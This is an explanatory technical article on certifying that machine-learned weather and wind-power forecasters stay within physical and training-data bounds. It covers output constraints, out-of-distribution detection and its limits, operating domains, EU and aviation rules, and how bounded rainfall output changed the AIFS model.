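# Keeping machine-learned forecasts within physical and training-data bounds: guarantees, out-of-distribution detection and how often it fails

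## What it means to certify that a forecaster stays in bounds

A forecaster is a model that uses present information to predict a future quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, a river's level in six hours or a wind farm's power output. Traditional weather models solve equations from physics. A learned forecaster is a general formula, usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers a computer has fitted to past records. Learned models are fast, and in ordinary conditions many of them match or beat traditional ones. But their output can be physically impossible, and it can be badly wrong, with no outward sign, when conditions differ from those in the records.

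Certifying a forecaster means producing a certificate, which is a checkable argument that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. Usually the property is that the output stays within some bound. Physical bounds come from nature or engineering. For example, rainfall cannot be negative, and a power plant cannot generate more than its installed capacity. Distributional bounds mark the region that the training data support.

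### What training does and what it leaves out

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned weather model, AIFS Single, daily since February 2025. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*. The model takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. In training, it makes predictions from moments in a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022. Each training step computes a weighted average of the squared differences between the model's predictions and the reconstruction, then slightly changes all the model's adjustable numbers to reduce that average. The first phase of training repeats this step 260,000 times. To forecast more than six hours ahead, the model uses its own predictions as inputs, which is called a rollout. A second phase trains it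 on rollouts of up to three days.

Squared error depends only on a prediction's distance from the recorded value. If the true rainfall is 0, predictions of −3 and +3 have the same squared error, although only +3 is possible. The last step of an ordinary network is a weighted sum, which can be any number, so neither the error measure nor the network rules out impossible values. An earlier version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall, and the global model in *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) can predict negative humidity without explicit constraints.

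A network gives no warning when it extrapolates, because it returns a number for every input of the right shape and nothing in the output distinguishes an extrapolated forecast from a routine one. Training fits the network's values near the recorded cases, and elsewhere they depend on how the fitted formula happens to continue. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), the statistician Sebastian Engelke says that neural networks struggle to extrapolate beyond previously observed values. The study behind the release found that learned models underestimate record-breaking weather.

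### Three failures at an invented wind farm

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster uses wind speed, temperature and recent production to predict how much power a wind farm's turbines will generate over the next hour. The farm has an installed capacity of 100 MW, so the physical bounds are 0 and 100 MW.

On a calm night the forecaster gives −3 MW. That is impossible, and a one-line check against the bound rejects it.

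On a winter morning with strong wind, a forecaster predicts that a wind farm will generate 95 MW, but ice on the blades has stopped the turbines and the farm generates nothing. The forecast is possible and, at that wind speed, would be right on most days. Standard practice can easily produce this error. *Wind Farm Icing Loss Forecast Pertinent to Winter Extremes* (Gao, Dasari and Hong, 2021) notes that people who train wind-power models mostly remove hours of extreme weather from the records as outliers, because the fit improves without them. A model trained on the remaining records has only examples in which strong wind means high output. The paper also cites a survey that puts 20 to 30% of wind installations in cold climates, so icing is not an unusual problem.

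Ice built up on turbine blades in Finland and Sweden in the winter of 2026, according to Vaasan Sähkö's *electricity market analysis winter 2026* (2026). The Estonian broadcaster ERR reports in *Tuulikute jäätumine Soomes on elektri hinna üles viinud* that Finland's 9,433 MW of wind capacity delivered 430 MW one Tuesday afternoon that winter, and blames low wind as well as ice. The same fraction of the invented farm's capacity would be less than 5 MW.

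For the last failure, suppose the farm's wind gauge sticks at 8 m/s while the real wind dies down. The forecaster predicts 45 MW, which is sensible for 8 m/s, but the farm generates 2 MW. Both the reading and the forecast look ordinary.

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested how faults of this kind affect forecasters. One of their four tasks is to predict a single turbine's power six hours ahead from 96 hours of history on 65 input channels. They corrupted the history with eight simulated faults, including drift, noise, missing data and stuck sensors, but left the true outcome unchanged. They then divided the squared error under each fault by the squared error on clean data. Even the simplest method, which repeats the last reading, had a ratio of 1.32 under its worst fault. Two architectures slightly beat a third on clean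 turbine data, but the third had the lowest error under the faults, so choosing a forecaster by its clean-data accuracy would have missed the one that handled faults best. The faults are synthetic and their severity is set on a standardised scale, and Windmann and colleagues warn that scores on them "cannot certify safety".

Training records also contain faulty readings. *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) describes cleaning data from a British wind farm, where some bad readings fall within the physical range. A range check misses these, so the procedure looks for them in an image of the curve relating wind speed to power.

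A physical bound on the output therefore rejects the −3 MW forecast but accepts the other two. Tightening the bound does not help, because any fixed limit low enough to exclude 95 MW on the icy morning would also exclude 95 MW on every windy day when it is correct. The icy-morning forecast is wrong given the conditions, which a limit on the output alone does not take into account.

### Four kinds of assurance

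Engineers can build the bound into the network by adding a final step that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 100 with 100, or by using a smooth function with the same range. The guarantee then covers every input, including bad readings from a broken sensor. It assumes that the limits are right and that the software computes what the formula prescribes. Rounding alone can break the second assumption. The storm-resolving model mentioned above has a humidity formula that mathematically cannot go negative, but its builders still enforce a tiny minimum value during rollouts to remove negative values left by numerical error.

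Assurance by proof concerns a region of inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard definition. A specification is a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on the input x and Ψ a condition on the output. The verification problem for a network N is to decide whether

Φ(x) implies Ψ(N(x)), for every x.

For the wind farm, Φ might be "the measured wind speed is below 3 m/s, and the other inputs lie within their usual ranges" and Ψ "the output is below 5 MW". A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, either certifies the statement or returns a counterexample, an input for which the statement is false. Certification is much stronger than testing a million inputs and finding no violation. But the guarantee covers only inputs inside the region, and the region is hard to choose. Real data usually fill only a small part of the input space, as *Neural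 Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so a simple box of allowed values includes many combinations that never occur, and a counterexample may be one of them.

Under a statistical guarantee, each forecast comes with an interval, say 40 to 62 MW, and a stated share of outcomes will fall inside their intervals. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble those used to calibrate the intervals. It applies to the average over all hours, not to any particular hour. Intervals with a 90% guarantee may miss the outcome in 876 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the hypothetical farm has 200 icy hours a year, the intervals could miss in every one of them and the guarantee could still hold.

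The remaining option is detection, in which a rule called a detector flags unfamiliar cases so that an operator can set the forecast aside. A detector comes with two error rates, measured on particular test cases, and it relies on unfamiliar cases standing out in whatever quantity it computes. That assumption can fail. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that common detectors measure either uncertainty in the prediction or distance between the network's internal features, neither of which is the same as unfamiliarity. At the wind farm, a gusty spring day is familiar even though its forecast is uncertain. The icy morning could easily be unfamiliar but have a forecast with low uncertainty, because in the cleaned records a strong, steady wind always went with high output.

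Of the four, only detection and proof could handle the icy morning, and proof could do so only if the specification covers ice.

### Coverage, false alarms and misses

The word "coverage" has two meanings in this field. In work on intervals, it is the share of outcomes that fall inside them, and the unambiguous name for this is "interval coverage". In work on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, it is the share of cases the model does answer, and "answer rate" is a better name. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage in this second sense, as the probability that a selection function accepts the input, and pairs it with risk, the average error over the accepted cases.

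Suppose the wind-farm forecaster withholds its forecast in 200 of 1,000 hours and issues an interval in the other 800, of which 720 contain the outcome. Its answer rate is 80% and its interval coverage is 90%, and either number could accurately be reported as "coverage". Either is also easy to inflate by itself, because a forecaster reaches 100% interval coverage if it always issues an interval from 0 to 100 MW, and a 100% answer rate if it never withholds a forecast.

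The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples are assumed to come from. An input or output is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The icy morning is OOD for a forecaster whose builders deleted icy hours from the records. An input can be OOD even if no single reading is extreme. Strong wind and frost are each common in the training data. The stuck gauge gives a value that occurs every week, but seeing that value hour after hour is unusual.

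A false alarm is an in-distribution case that the detector flags. If it flags 50 of 1,000 ordinary hours, the false-alarm rate is 5%. A miss is an OOD case that the detector accepts, so a detector that accepts 60 of 200 icy hours has a miss rate of 30%.

How low both rates can go together depends on how different the two distributions are, and the usual measure is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) writes it, for distributions P and Q with densities f_P and f_Q, as

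δ(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| dx.

When x takes a few classes instead of continuous values, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose ordinary hours at the invented farm are calm 30% of the time, moderate 50% and windy 20%, while icy hours are calm 10%, moderate 50% and windy 40%. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, and half their sum is 20, so the distance is 0.2. This is the largest difference in probability for any event, and the event "it is windy" reaches it, with a probability of 40% in icy hours and 20% in ordinary hours.

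The total variation distance limits every detector, because the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of flagged cases can differ by at most that distance. The share of OOD cases that a detector catches can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than that distance. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies this inequality to software that tries to recognise machine-written essays, but it holds for any pair of distributions. A detector that uses only the wind class, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, can catch at most 25% of icy hours. The best rule available here, which flags a quarter of the windy hours at random, catches only 10%. A cleverer algorithm can't raise that ceiling, but better measurements can, since temperature and humidity separate icy hours from ordinary ones far more sharply than wind does.

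### How far the word "certified" reaches

A forecast can stay in bounds and still be wrong. A program that answers 50 MW every hour always satisfies the wind farm's bound. Large errors inside the bounds also happen in practice. ERR's *HS*, a summary of a story in the daily Helsingin Sanomat, reports that at six in the evening one 9 January, the Finnish grid operator Fingrid had a wind forecast of 2,780 MW while the turbines were producing 5,700 MW. The summary does not specify whether a learned model made that forecast, but no limit based on installed capacity would have caught the error.

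Enforcing a limit can also remove the evidence that a model is getting worse. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, found this while training a model of the global atmosphere, in which total rainfall must equal evaporation minus any increase in the water the air holds. They multiplied the predicted rainfall everywhere by whatever factor made the totals balance, and computed the training error on the corrected field. If the raw rainfall doubles, the factor halves and the corrected field is unchanged, so the training error contained no information about the raw total. Over 18 passes through the training data, the corrected totals balanced to machine precision at every step, while the raw total went from 4.0% too low to 19.8% too low and the necessary correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%.

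Chapman and colleagues lost the diagnostic, but they did not show that the delivered rainfall became worse, and its global total moved slightly closer to the target. Once they computed the error on the raw prediction and added a penalty for imbalance, the correction fell below 1% within one further pass. Similarly, if the final layer of the wind farm's forecaster turns every negative value into 0, a check for negative outputs will always pass, so an engineer who wants to notice a drift from −3 to −20 has to log the values before that layer.

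The other restriction is that a certificate is only as good as its specification. An ordinary program often has a natural specification, such as that it should finish and not get stuck. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that for neural networks it may be unclear what correctness means. Perhaps for this reason, research on formal verification has concentrated on a narrow set of properties, chiefly local robustness (small changes to an input should not change the output much), according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying learned models. It also points to a gap between the program people specify and the one they prove things about. For instance, networks usually work on rescaled numbers, so a limit of 100 MW has to be converted to another figure for the verifier, and a mistake in that conversion yields a valid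 proof of the wrong statement.

Whether 0 MW is a valid lower limit depends on how "output" is defined. *Image-Based Abnormal Data Detection and Cleaning Algorithm via Wind Power Curve* (2023) notes that when a turbine draws power from the grid, its control system records a negative output, usually close to zero. Output can't be negative if it means what the turbines generate. But if it means the reading on the meter at the grid connection, a small negative value can be the correct forecast, and a forecaster certified never to go below zero will be wrong whenever the reading is negative.

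## Writing down the physical limits and the conditions the model was trained for

A specification starts by naming the quantity, because the floor of zero applies to the power a wind farm's turbines generate but not to the reading on its grid meter. In *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics*, Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026) use the measurement term "measurand" for the quantity someone intends to measure, and they warn that choosing it can take some thought. For example, a grid operator may want a forecast of a substation's load or only a warning of overload. A model chosen only for its overload warnings may predict ordinary loads badly. Suppose the engineers at the invented 100 MW wind farm choose the hourly average of the power its turbines generate.

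### Physical bounds, from a fixed range to an approximate balance

The simplest bound is a fixed range on one output. With y for the farm's output in MW, it is

0 ≤ y ≤ 100.

Other bounds relate outputs to each other. Many weather models predict total rainfall R and also its convective part C, the rain from showers and thunderstorms that rising warm air produces. A part cannot exceed the whole, so

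0 ≤ C ≤ R.

A forecast of 5 mm of total rain, 7 mm of it convective, is impossible, but a range check passes it because each value is plausible on its own.

Conservation laws are more demanding, because they connect a prediction to the state before it. If a reservoir holds a volume S, and water enters at a rate I and leaves at a rate O, then after a time Δt

S(t + Δt) = S(t) + (I − O) Δt.

If 50 m³/s flows into the reservoir and 30 m³/s flows out, it gains 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 m³ in an hour, and a forecast of any other gain violates conservation of mass. Chapman and colleagues enforced the same kind of balance for global rainfall. Such a balance is exact only if it includes every flow. If the reservoir also leaks, a model that satisfies the equation above must get at least one of its numbers wrong.

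Some balances are only approximately true. Outside the tropics and well above the ground, the wind blows almost along the lines of equal pressure, at a speed close to

v_g = G / (ρ f),

where G is the rate at which pressure changes across the wind, ρ is the density of the air and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation (about 0.0001 per second at middle latitudes). If pressure changes by 1 hPa over 100 km and the density is 1.2 kg/m³, v_g is 8.3 m/s. Real winds depart from this value, especially near fronts and in tight storms, and the departures are part of what makes air rise and rain fall. A specification that demanded v = v_g would therefore forbid real weather. The usable form has a tolerance:

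|v − v_g| ≤ ε.

Someone has to choose ε after looking at how far recorded winds depart from the balance, because no law of physics sets its value. This physical bound therefore depends partly on the historical record.

### Three ways to outline the training data

Let the training inputs be x₁, …, x_N, each a list of d numbers such as wind speed, temperature and humidity. The bounding box contains every input whose numbers all lie within their own recorded ranges:

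min_i x_ij ≤ x_j ≤ max_i x_ij, for every j from 1 to d.

The convex hull contains every weighted average of training inputs:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with all λ_i ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1.

In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The high-density region uses the probability density p of the training distribution:

p(x) ≥ t,

with the threshold t chosen so that the region holds a set share of the distribution, say 99%. By design, 1% of ordinary cases then fall outside.

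Suppose the invented farm's records include winds up to 24 m/s and temperatures up to 31 °C, but the strongest winds all came in winter. The box includes 24 m/s at 31 °C, a combination that nobody has recorded, while the hull excludes it. However, the hull includes any gaps within the data. Suppose the engineers deleted the icy hours but kept two damp hours when the blades happened to stay clear, one at 3 °C and 98% humidity and the other at −9 °C and 96%. The average of the two, −3 °C and 97%, is icing weather, but it lies inside the hull. Only the high-density region can exclude it, because the deletions left a gap where p is close to zero.

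### Why the box and the hull fail in many dimensions

A ball inside the smallest cube that holds it fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 52% in three. In d dimensions the share is

π^(d/2) / (2^d Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2 when d is even. For d = 10 this gives 306 / (1,024 × 120), or about 0.25%. If the training inputs fill the ball, 99.75% of their bounding box is empty, and a check against the box accepts all of it.

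The box rarely flags ordinary cases. If hours were independent draws, a new value of one input would fall outside the range of N earlier ones with probability 2/(N + 1), so with 65 inputs and a year of hourly records, the box would flag at most 1.5% of ordinary hours. An engineer who looks only at this false-alarm rate will think the box works well.

The hull has the opposite fault. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, rely on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of N earlier points goes to zero if

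N < 2^(d/2) / d.

The turbine benchmark of Windmann and colleagues has 65 input channels. For 65 dimensions, the threshold is about 93 million records, which a wind farm recording once an hour would need more than 10,000 years to collect.

Balestriero and colleagues are too optimistic when they also state the converse, that new points almost surely fall inside the hull once N passes the threshold. A new point is outside the hull whenever a flat cut through it leaves no training points on one side. In a 65-dimensional ball, half of all points are so close to the surface that a flat cut through any one of them can leave less than one part in 10^54 of the volume on the outer side, and no feasible number of records would include a point there. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the general point that a model for high-dimensional data has to extrapolate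 even when new cases come from the training distribution, because volume concentrates near the boundary.

Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three collections of images. They turned each image into 512 numbers and kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. With 10 numbers, between 81 and 95% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, depending on the collection and the conversion. The share fell to 12 to 52% with 20 numbers and 0 to 22% with 30. Since the test images came from the same collections as the training images, a detector that flagged everything outside the hull would have wrongly flagged at least 78% of the test images with 30 numbers.

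The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data. Data from 65 channels therefore count as four-dimensional if every channel is a weighted sum of the same four underlying numbers, but as 65-dimensional if the channels follow a single underlying number along a curve that bends through all 65 dimensions.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagrees with Balestriero and colleagues about which space the hull should be drawn in. The paper uses a second network to compress the values in a network's last hidden layer. A few dimensions are enough, and most test cases lie inside the hull in the compressed space. But compression can hide the fact that a point lies outside the hull. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, yet Balestriero and colleagues found that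 eight common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions fail to preserve this property. Both papers reject hull membership as the test of whether a model will do well on a new case.

The high-density region is therefore the definition worth writing down, though it has problems too. Nobody knows p exactly, and the sparse data that leave the box mostly empty also make p hard to estimate, so practical detectors use approximations based on distance or density. The region also depends on how an engineer expresses the inputs. For example, replacing wind speed with its cube changes which hours count as dense.

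### A past maximum is not a physical limit

It is tempting to read the physical limits off the records and cap the forecast at the highest value so far:

y ≤ max(y₁, …, y_n).

A model under this cap cannot predict a record flood or heatwave, however clear the signs are, because every new record is above the cap by definition. Learned models already tend to underestimate record-breaking weather, and the cap guarantees that they will.

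New records are also common when many places are counted. AIFS Single was trained on 44 years of weather. If years were independent and the climate stayed the same, any given place would have a 1/45 chance (about 2%) of a new maximum in the next year, and a 10/54 chance (about 19%) in the next ten years. Across 1,000 places, that is about 22 new maxima a year on average. A warming climate makes new heat records more likely.

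The historical range sometimes reflects people's actions more than natural limits. Kok and colleagues describe a grid operator who acts whenever a cable is about to overload. Because the operator prevents every overload, the records contain none, and a model trained on them may never predict one. The operator might then discover the problem only after a cable is damaged. Their remedy is to correct the training data by estimating what the load would have been if the operator had done nothing.

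The opposite mistake is to set a limit so wide that it catches almost no bad forecasts. Air temperature never falls below −273.15 °C, for example, but a forecast is unlikely to break that limit. At the invented farm, the 100 MW limit is almost as useless on a calm night, because a forecast of 60 MW would pass despite being far too high.

A better limit depends on the inputs through physics. A turbine can extract at most 16/27 of the energy in the wind that passes through its rotor, a result known as the Betz limit. For a rotor of area A in air of density ρ, the power is therefore at most

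(16/27) × ½ ρ A v³.

If the farm has 25 turbines with rotors 130 m across, this comes to about 0.12 v³ MW in standard air, where v is the wind speed in m/s. At a steady 5 m/s, the farm cannot generate more than 15 MW, regardless of what the records contain.

Even this limit can be wrong if it is specified carelessly. Air at −15 °C is about 12% denser than standard air, and high pressure adds a little more, so 0.14 is a safer factor than 0.12. The formula must also use the hour's average of v³, which is larger than the cube of the average wind speed. If the wind blows at 2 m/s for half an hour and 8 m/s for the other half, the average speed is 5 m/s. The average of v³ is 260, but 5³ is 125. A limit computed from the hourly average wind speed would reject correct forecasts in gusty hours.

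A historical range is still useful as a distributional bound. If the farm has never passed 91 MW because a few turbines were always under repair, a forecast of 98 MW is unfamiliar but possible, so it should be flagged rather than cut to 91 MW.

### The declared operating domain

An operating domain is the written list of conditions for which a system is approved. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for two such lists. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, including weather and geography. The operational design domain refines it for the learned component, and is used both to choose training data and to monitor data in use. EASA allows correlated ranges, where the range of one quantity depends on the value of another, so a domain can be much tighter than a bounding box. The accompanying scenarios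 should include degraded operation, when the system does not perform as expected.

EASA gives developers little help with the format, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table-based language for both lists. A short table could combine the physical bounds and the operating domain for the invented wind farm. The fallback is the forecast or action that replaces the learned forecast.

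| Condition | Basis | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output between 0 and 100 MW | Installed capacity | Reject the forecast |
| Output at most 0.14 × the hour's average of v³ | Betz limit and the wind reading | Reject the forecast and inspect the gauge |
| Wind up to 24 m/s, temperature −15 to 31 °C | Range of the training records | Use the fallback |
| Humidity below 90% whenever it is colder than 2 °C | Icy hours deleted from the records | Use the fallback |
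| Wind reading changes at least once in three hours | Behaviour of a working gauge | Use the fallback |

The forecast of −3 MW fails the first condition, the icy morning fails the fourth and the stuck gauge fails the fifth. Because the fourth condition is a simple rule, it also blocks forecasts on damp, frosty days when no ice forms.

A table like this covers only the conditions its writers thought of. Kok and colleagues suggest looking for influences that have left no trace in the data, such as snow, desert dust in the rain, a new solar farm or a big televised match. Their example forecaster was trained on three months of measurements, which may include no snow unless they were taken in winter. They also explain why wind above the recorded range makes load hard to forecast. Wind farms might produce a great deal of power, or almost none because operators have shut them down for safety, and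 the model may be unable to distinguish the two cases. Correcting a biased sensor may also worsen the forecasts of a model trained on the biased readings, so the domain should name the instruments too.

### What the official texts ask, and of which forecasters

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match this robustness duty to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which covers noisy inputs and shifts away from the training distribution. They point out that the Act defines neither "robustness" nor "consistent" performance.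 The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, and Article 15 sets no numerical limit.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

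Few forecasting systems seem to be high-risk. In the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, the category covers only "safety components", which *Recital 55* of the Act describes as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance includes a system that predicts sewage overflow affecting drinking water, but excludes forecasts of energy demand and grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but excludes these forecasts because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. On this reading, the wind farm's forecasting system is not high-risk either.

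The boundary is not entirely clear. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it only gives a human operator something to check. A detector could therefore be subject to requirements that do not apply to the forecasting model it monitors. The guidelines were still open for consultation when the law firm McCann FitzGerald described them in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Under the new law, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if its only purpose is to improve efficiency.

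Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to aviation products. In November 2025, EASA instead proposed detailed specifications that respond to the Act's high-risk requirements, and a proposed third issue of the concept paper is dated June 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA (2026), a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

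The 2024 concept paper covers safety-related uses in aviation, so a learned storm forecast inside an air traffic controller's tool could fall under it, but a wind farm's forecaster would not. It applies only to models frozen at approval, which excludes forecasters that keep learning in service. EASA will at first refuse learned components in the most safety-critical functions.

The framework of Kok and colleagues comes closest to ordinary electricity forecasting. It is an early outline from a European research project that runs until May 2028, and it has no legal force. Besides tests on past data, it includes continuous monitoring of the inputs, a search for worst cases and an analysis of uncertainty, because a single test is little evidence of how a model will perform after it is retrained. Kok and colleagues proposed the framework partly because the AI Act may require independent validation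 of software used to run the grid. If the Commission keeps its current examples, that requirement will not cover demand forecasts, and grid operators who want them validated will have to request it themselves.

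## Building physical limits into the model's output

Engineers can enforce some limits inside the forecaster instead of checking its output afterwards. A hard constraint is built into the model so that its output cannot break the limit. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training error whenever the model breaks a limit, which makes violations less likely but still possible.

### Functions that limit one output

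A fixed function can turn a network's raw value, which can be any number, into a permitted one. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

HardTanh has an upper limit too. The version that Moldovan and colleagues use for AIFS Single raises values below 0 to 0, lowers values above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the invented wind farm's forecaster multiplies the result by 100 MW, raw values of −0.03, 0.62 and 1.1 give forecasts of 0, 62 and 100 MW.

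HardTanh can also stop a part from exceeding the whole. Instead of predicting convective rainfall C directly, the network predicts a raw share c of the total rainfall R, and

C = HardTanh(c) × R.

With 5 mm of total rain, a raw share of 0.6 gives 3 mm of convective rain. A raw share of 1.4 is capped at 1 and gives 5 mm, so convective rain can never exceed the total.

A physical limit must be applied at the matching value on the network's own scale. Engineers usually rescale each quantity by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If rainfall averages 0.6 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, zero rain becomes −0.3 on the new scale. A ReLU, which cuts off values below zero on that scale, would then prevent any forecast below 0.6 mm. For quantities with a ReLU, AIFS Single therefore divides by the standard deviation without subtracting the average, which keeps zero at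 zero.

Both functions have flat stretches, which affect training because it follows the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each adjustable number. Suppose the raw value is 1.3 on an icy morning when the farm generates nothing. The forecast of 100 MW is badly wrong, but a raw value of 1.29 would give the same forecast, so the gradient is zero and that hour contributes nothing to training.

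### Completion and projection

Separate limits on each output can't enforce a balance, such as percentages adding up to 100, because a balance depends on several outputs together. One solution is completion, in which the network predicts every quantity except one and the balance supplies the last. Suppose a model forecasts the percentages of a region's electricity that come from solar, gas and hydro power, its only sources. If the model predicts 50 for solar and 30 for gas, hydro must be 20. However, errors in the predicted quantities all carry over to the last one. Predictions of 60 and 45 would leave −5 for hydro, which is impossible.

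Projection starts from predictions of all the quantities and moves them to the nearest point that satisfies the balance. Let y be the list of predictions and write the balances as Ay = b, where each row of A holds the weights of one balance and b holds the required totals. The corrected predictions are

y′ = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b).

The last bracket is how far the predictions miss the balance, and the matrices in front of it spread that error over the components. For three shares that must sum to 100, A is (1, 1, 1) and AAᵀ is 3, so the formula subtracts a third of the excess from each share. Predictions of (50, 30, 26) sum to 106 and become (48, 28, 24).

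If the balance holds exactly, this correction never moves the forecast further from the truth. For example, if the true shares are (47, 29, 24), the correction reduces the sum of squared errors from 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the balance does not hold, as in a reservoir with an unrecorded leak, the correction can make a good forecast worse.

The formula can make shares negative. For example, it turns (1, 60, 45) into (−1, 58, 43). Replacing −1 with 0 makes the sum 101 instead of 100, and projecting again makes the first share negative again. A constrained projection gives the nearest point that satisfies the balance and has no negative share. Here it sets the first share to 0 and subtracts the remaining excess of 5 equally from the other two, which gives (0, 57.5, 42.5).

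That case can be solved by hand, but there is no general formula for inequality limits. For these, *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) uses a numerical solver, which must also supply gradients if the projection is part of training. The paper also generalises the equal split by using a weighted projection, which can apply more of the correction to a component whose forecast is less certain. With independent errors whose variances are 1, 1 and 4, the excess of 6 is divided in the same proportions, so (50, 30, 26) becomes (49, 29, 22).

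### What the bounds changed in AIFS Single

AIFS Single 1.1.0 limits the following quantities:

| Limit | Function | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0 | ReLU | Total rain and snow, runoff, total water in the air column, sunlight at the surface, humidity at 13 levels |
| Between 0 and 1 | HardTanh | Total cloud cover, soil moisture in two layers |
| Between 0 and the total rain and snow | Share of the total | Convective rain and snow, snowfall |
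| Between 0 and the total cloud cover | Share of the total | Low, medium and high cloud |

The model does not bound its temperature, wind or pressure output. Its rainfall forecasts were up to 12% better at short range than the previous version's. When each day's rain was scored by category, the gain was about one day of lead time, so a five-day forecast was roughly as good as the previous version's four-day forecast.

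The new version also had more training data and other changes, so Moldovan and colleagues retrained it without the bound on total rainfall. They confirm in their *Response to Reviewers* that the two models differ only in that one ReLU. From June to August 2023, the only season they scored, the model without the bound did about as well as the previous version. The bound therefore accounts for most of the rainfall gain, but not for the 4 to 6% improvement in other quantities, which came mainly from the additional data, according to another controlled comparison.

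Clipping negative rainfall to zero after training is common, and the earlier AIFS did it too. Like training with a ReLU, this guarantees that rainfall is never negative, but the forecasts differ. Without a bound, the network must output exactly 0 in every dry place to avoid an error, which a smooth function rarely does. Its dry forecasts scatter on both sides of zero, and clipping removes the negative values but leaves the positive ones as false drizzle. With the ReLU in place during training, any negative raw value becomes exactly 0, so the network only has to produce a negative value in dry places.

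Moldovan and colleagues argue from the gradient of the squared error, which is 2(p − o) for a prediction p and an observation o. A prediction of −0.2 mm where no rain fell has a gradient of −0.4, and so does a prediction of 0.25 mm where 0.45 mm fell. Training therefore pushes both predictions upwards equally, although only the second has too little rain. They add that observations near zero average slightly above zero, because rainfall can't be negative, and that dry predictions therefore drift upwards into drizzle.

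The drift cannot be the whole explanation, because the bound doesn't change which forecast has the lowest squared error. If the same inputs sometimes lead to a dry day and sometimes to drizzle, that forecast is a small positive value. The bound helps in places that are clearly dry, where it makes it easy for the model to output zero. In one five-day forecast, the unbounded model gave zero or negative rain at about 10% of grid points and the bounded model at about 30%. Light rain, up to 0.5 mm in six hours, covered about 60% of points without the bound and 40% with it. Clipping the unbounded model's output would not remove the extra light rain, because clipping only changes negative values.

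The ReLU is flat below zero, so rainfall errors do not correct negative raw values. These values are still very low over the Sahara and rise towards zero near rain, so they are not just noise. Moldovan and colleagues suggest that the network computes rainfall from the same internal features as humidity, and that humidity errors keep training those features. The evidence is modest, since the correlation with humidity is only about 0.3 in a single forecast.

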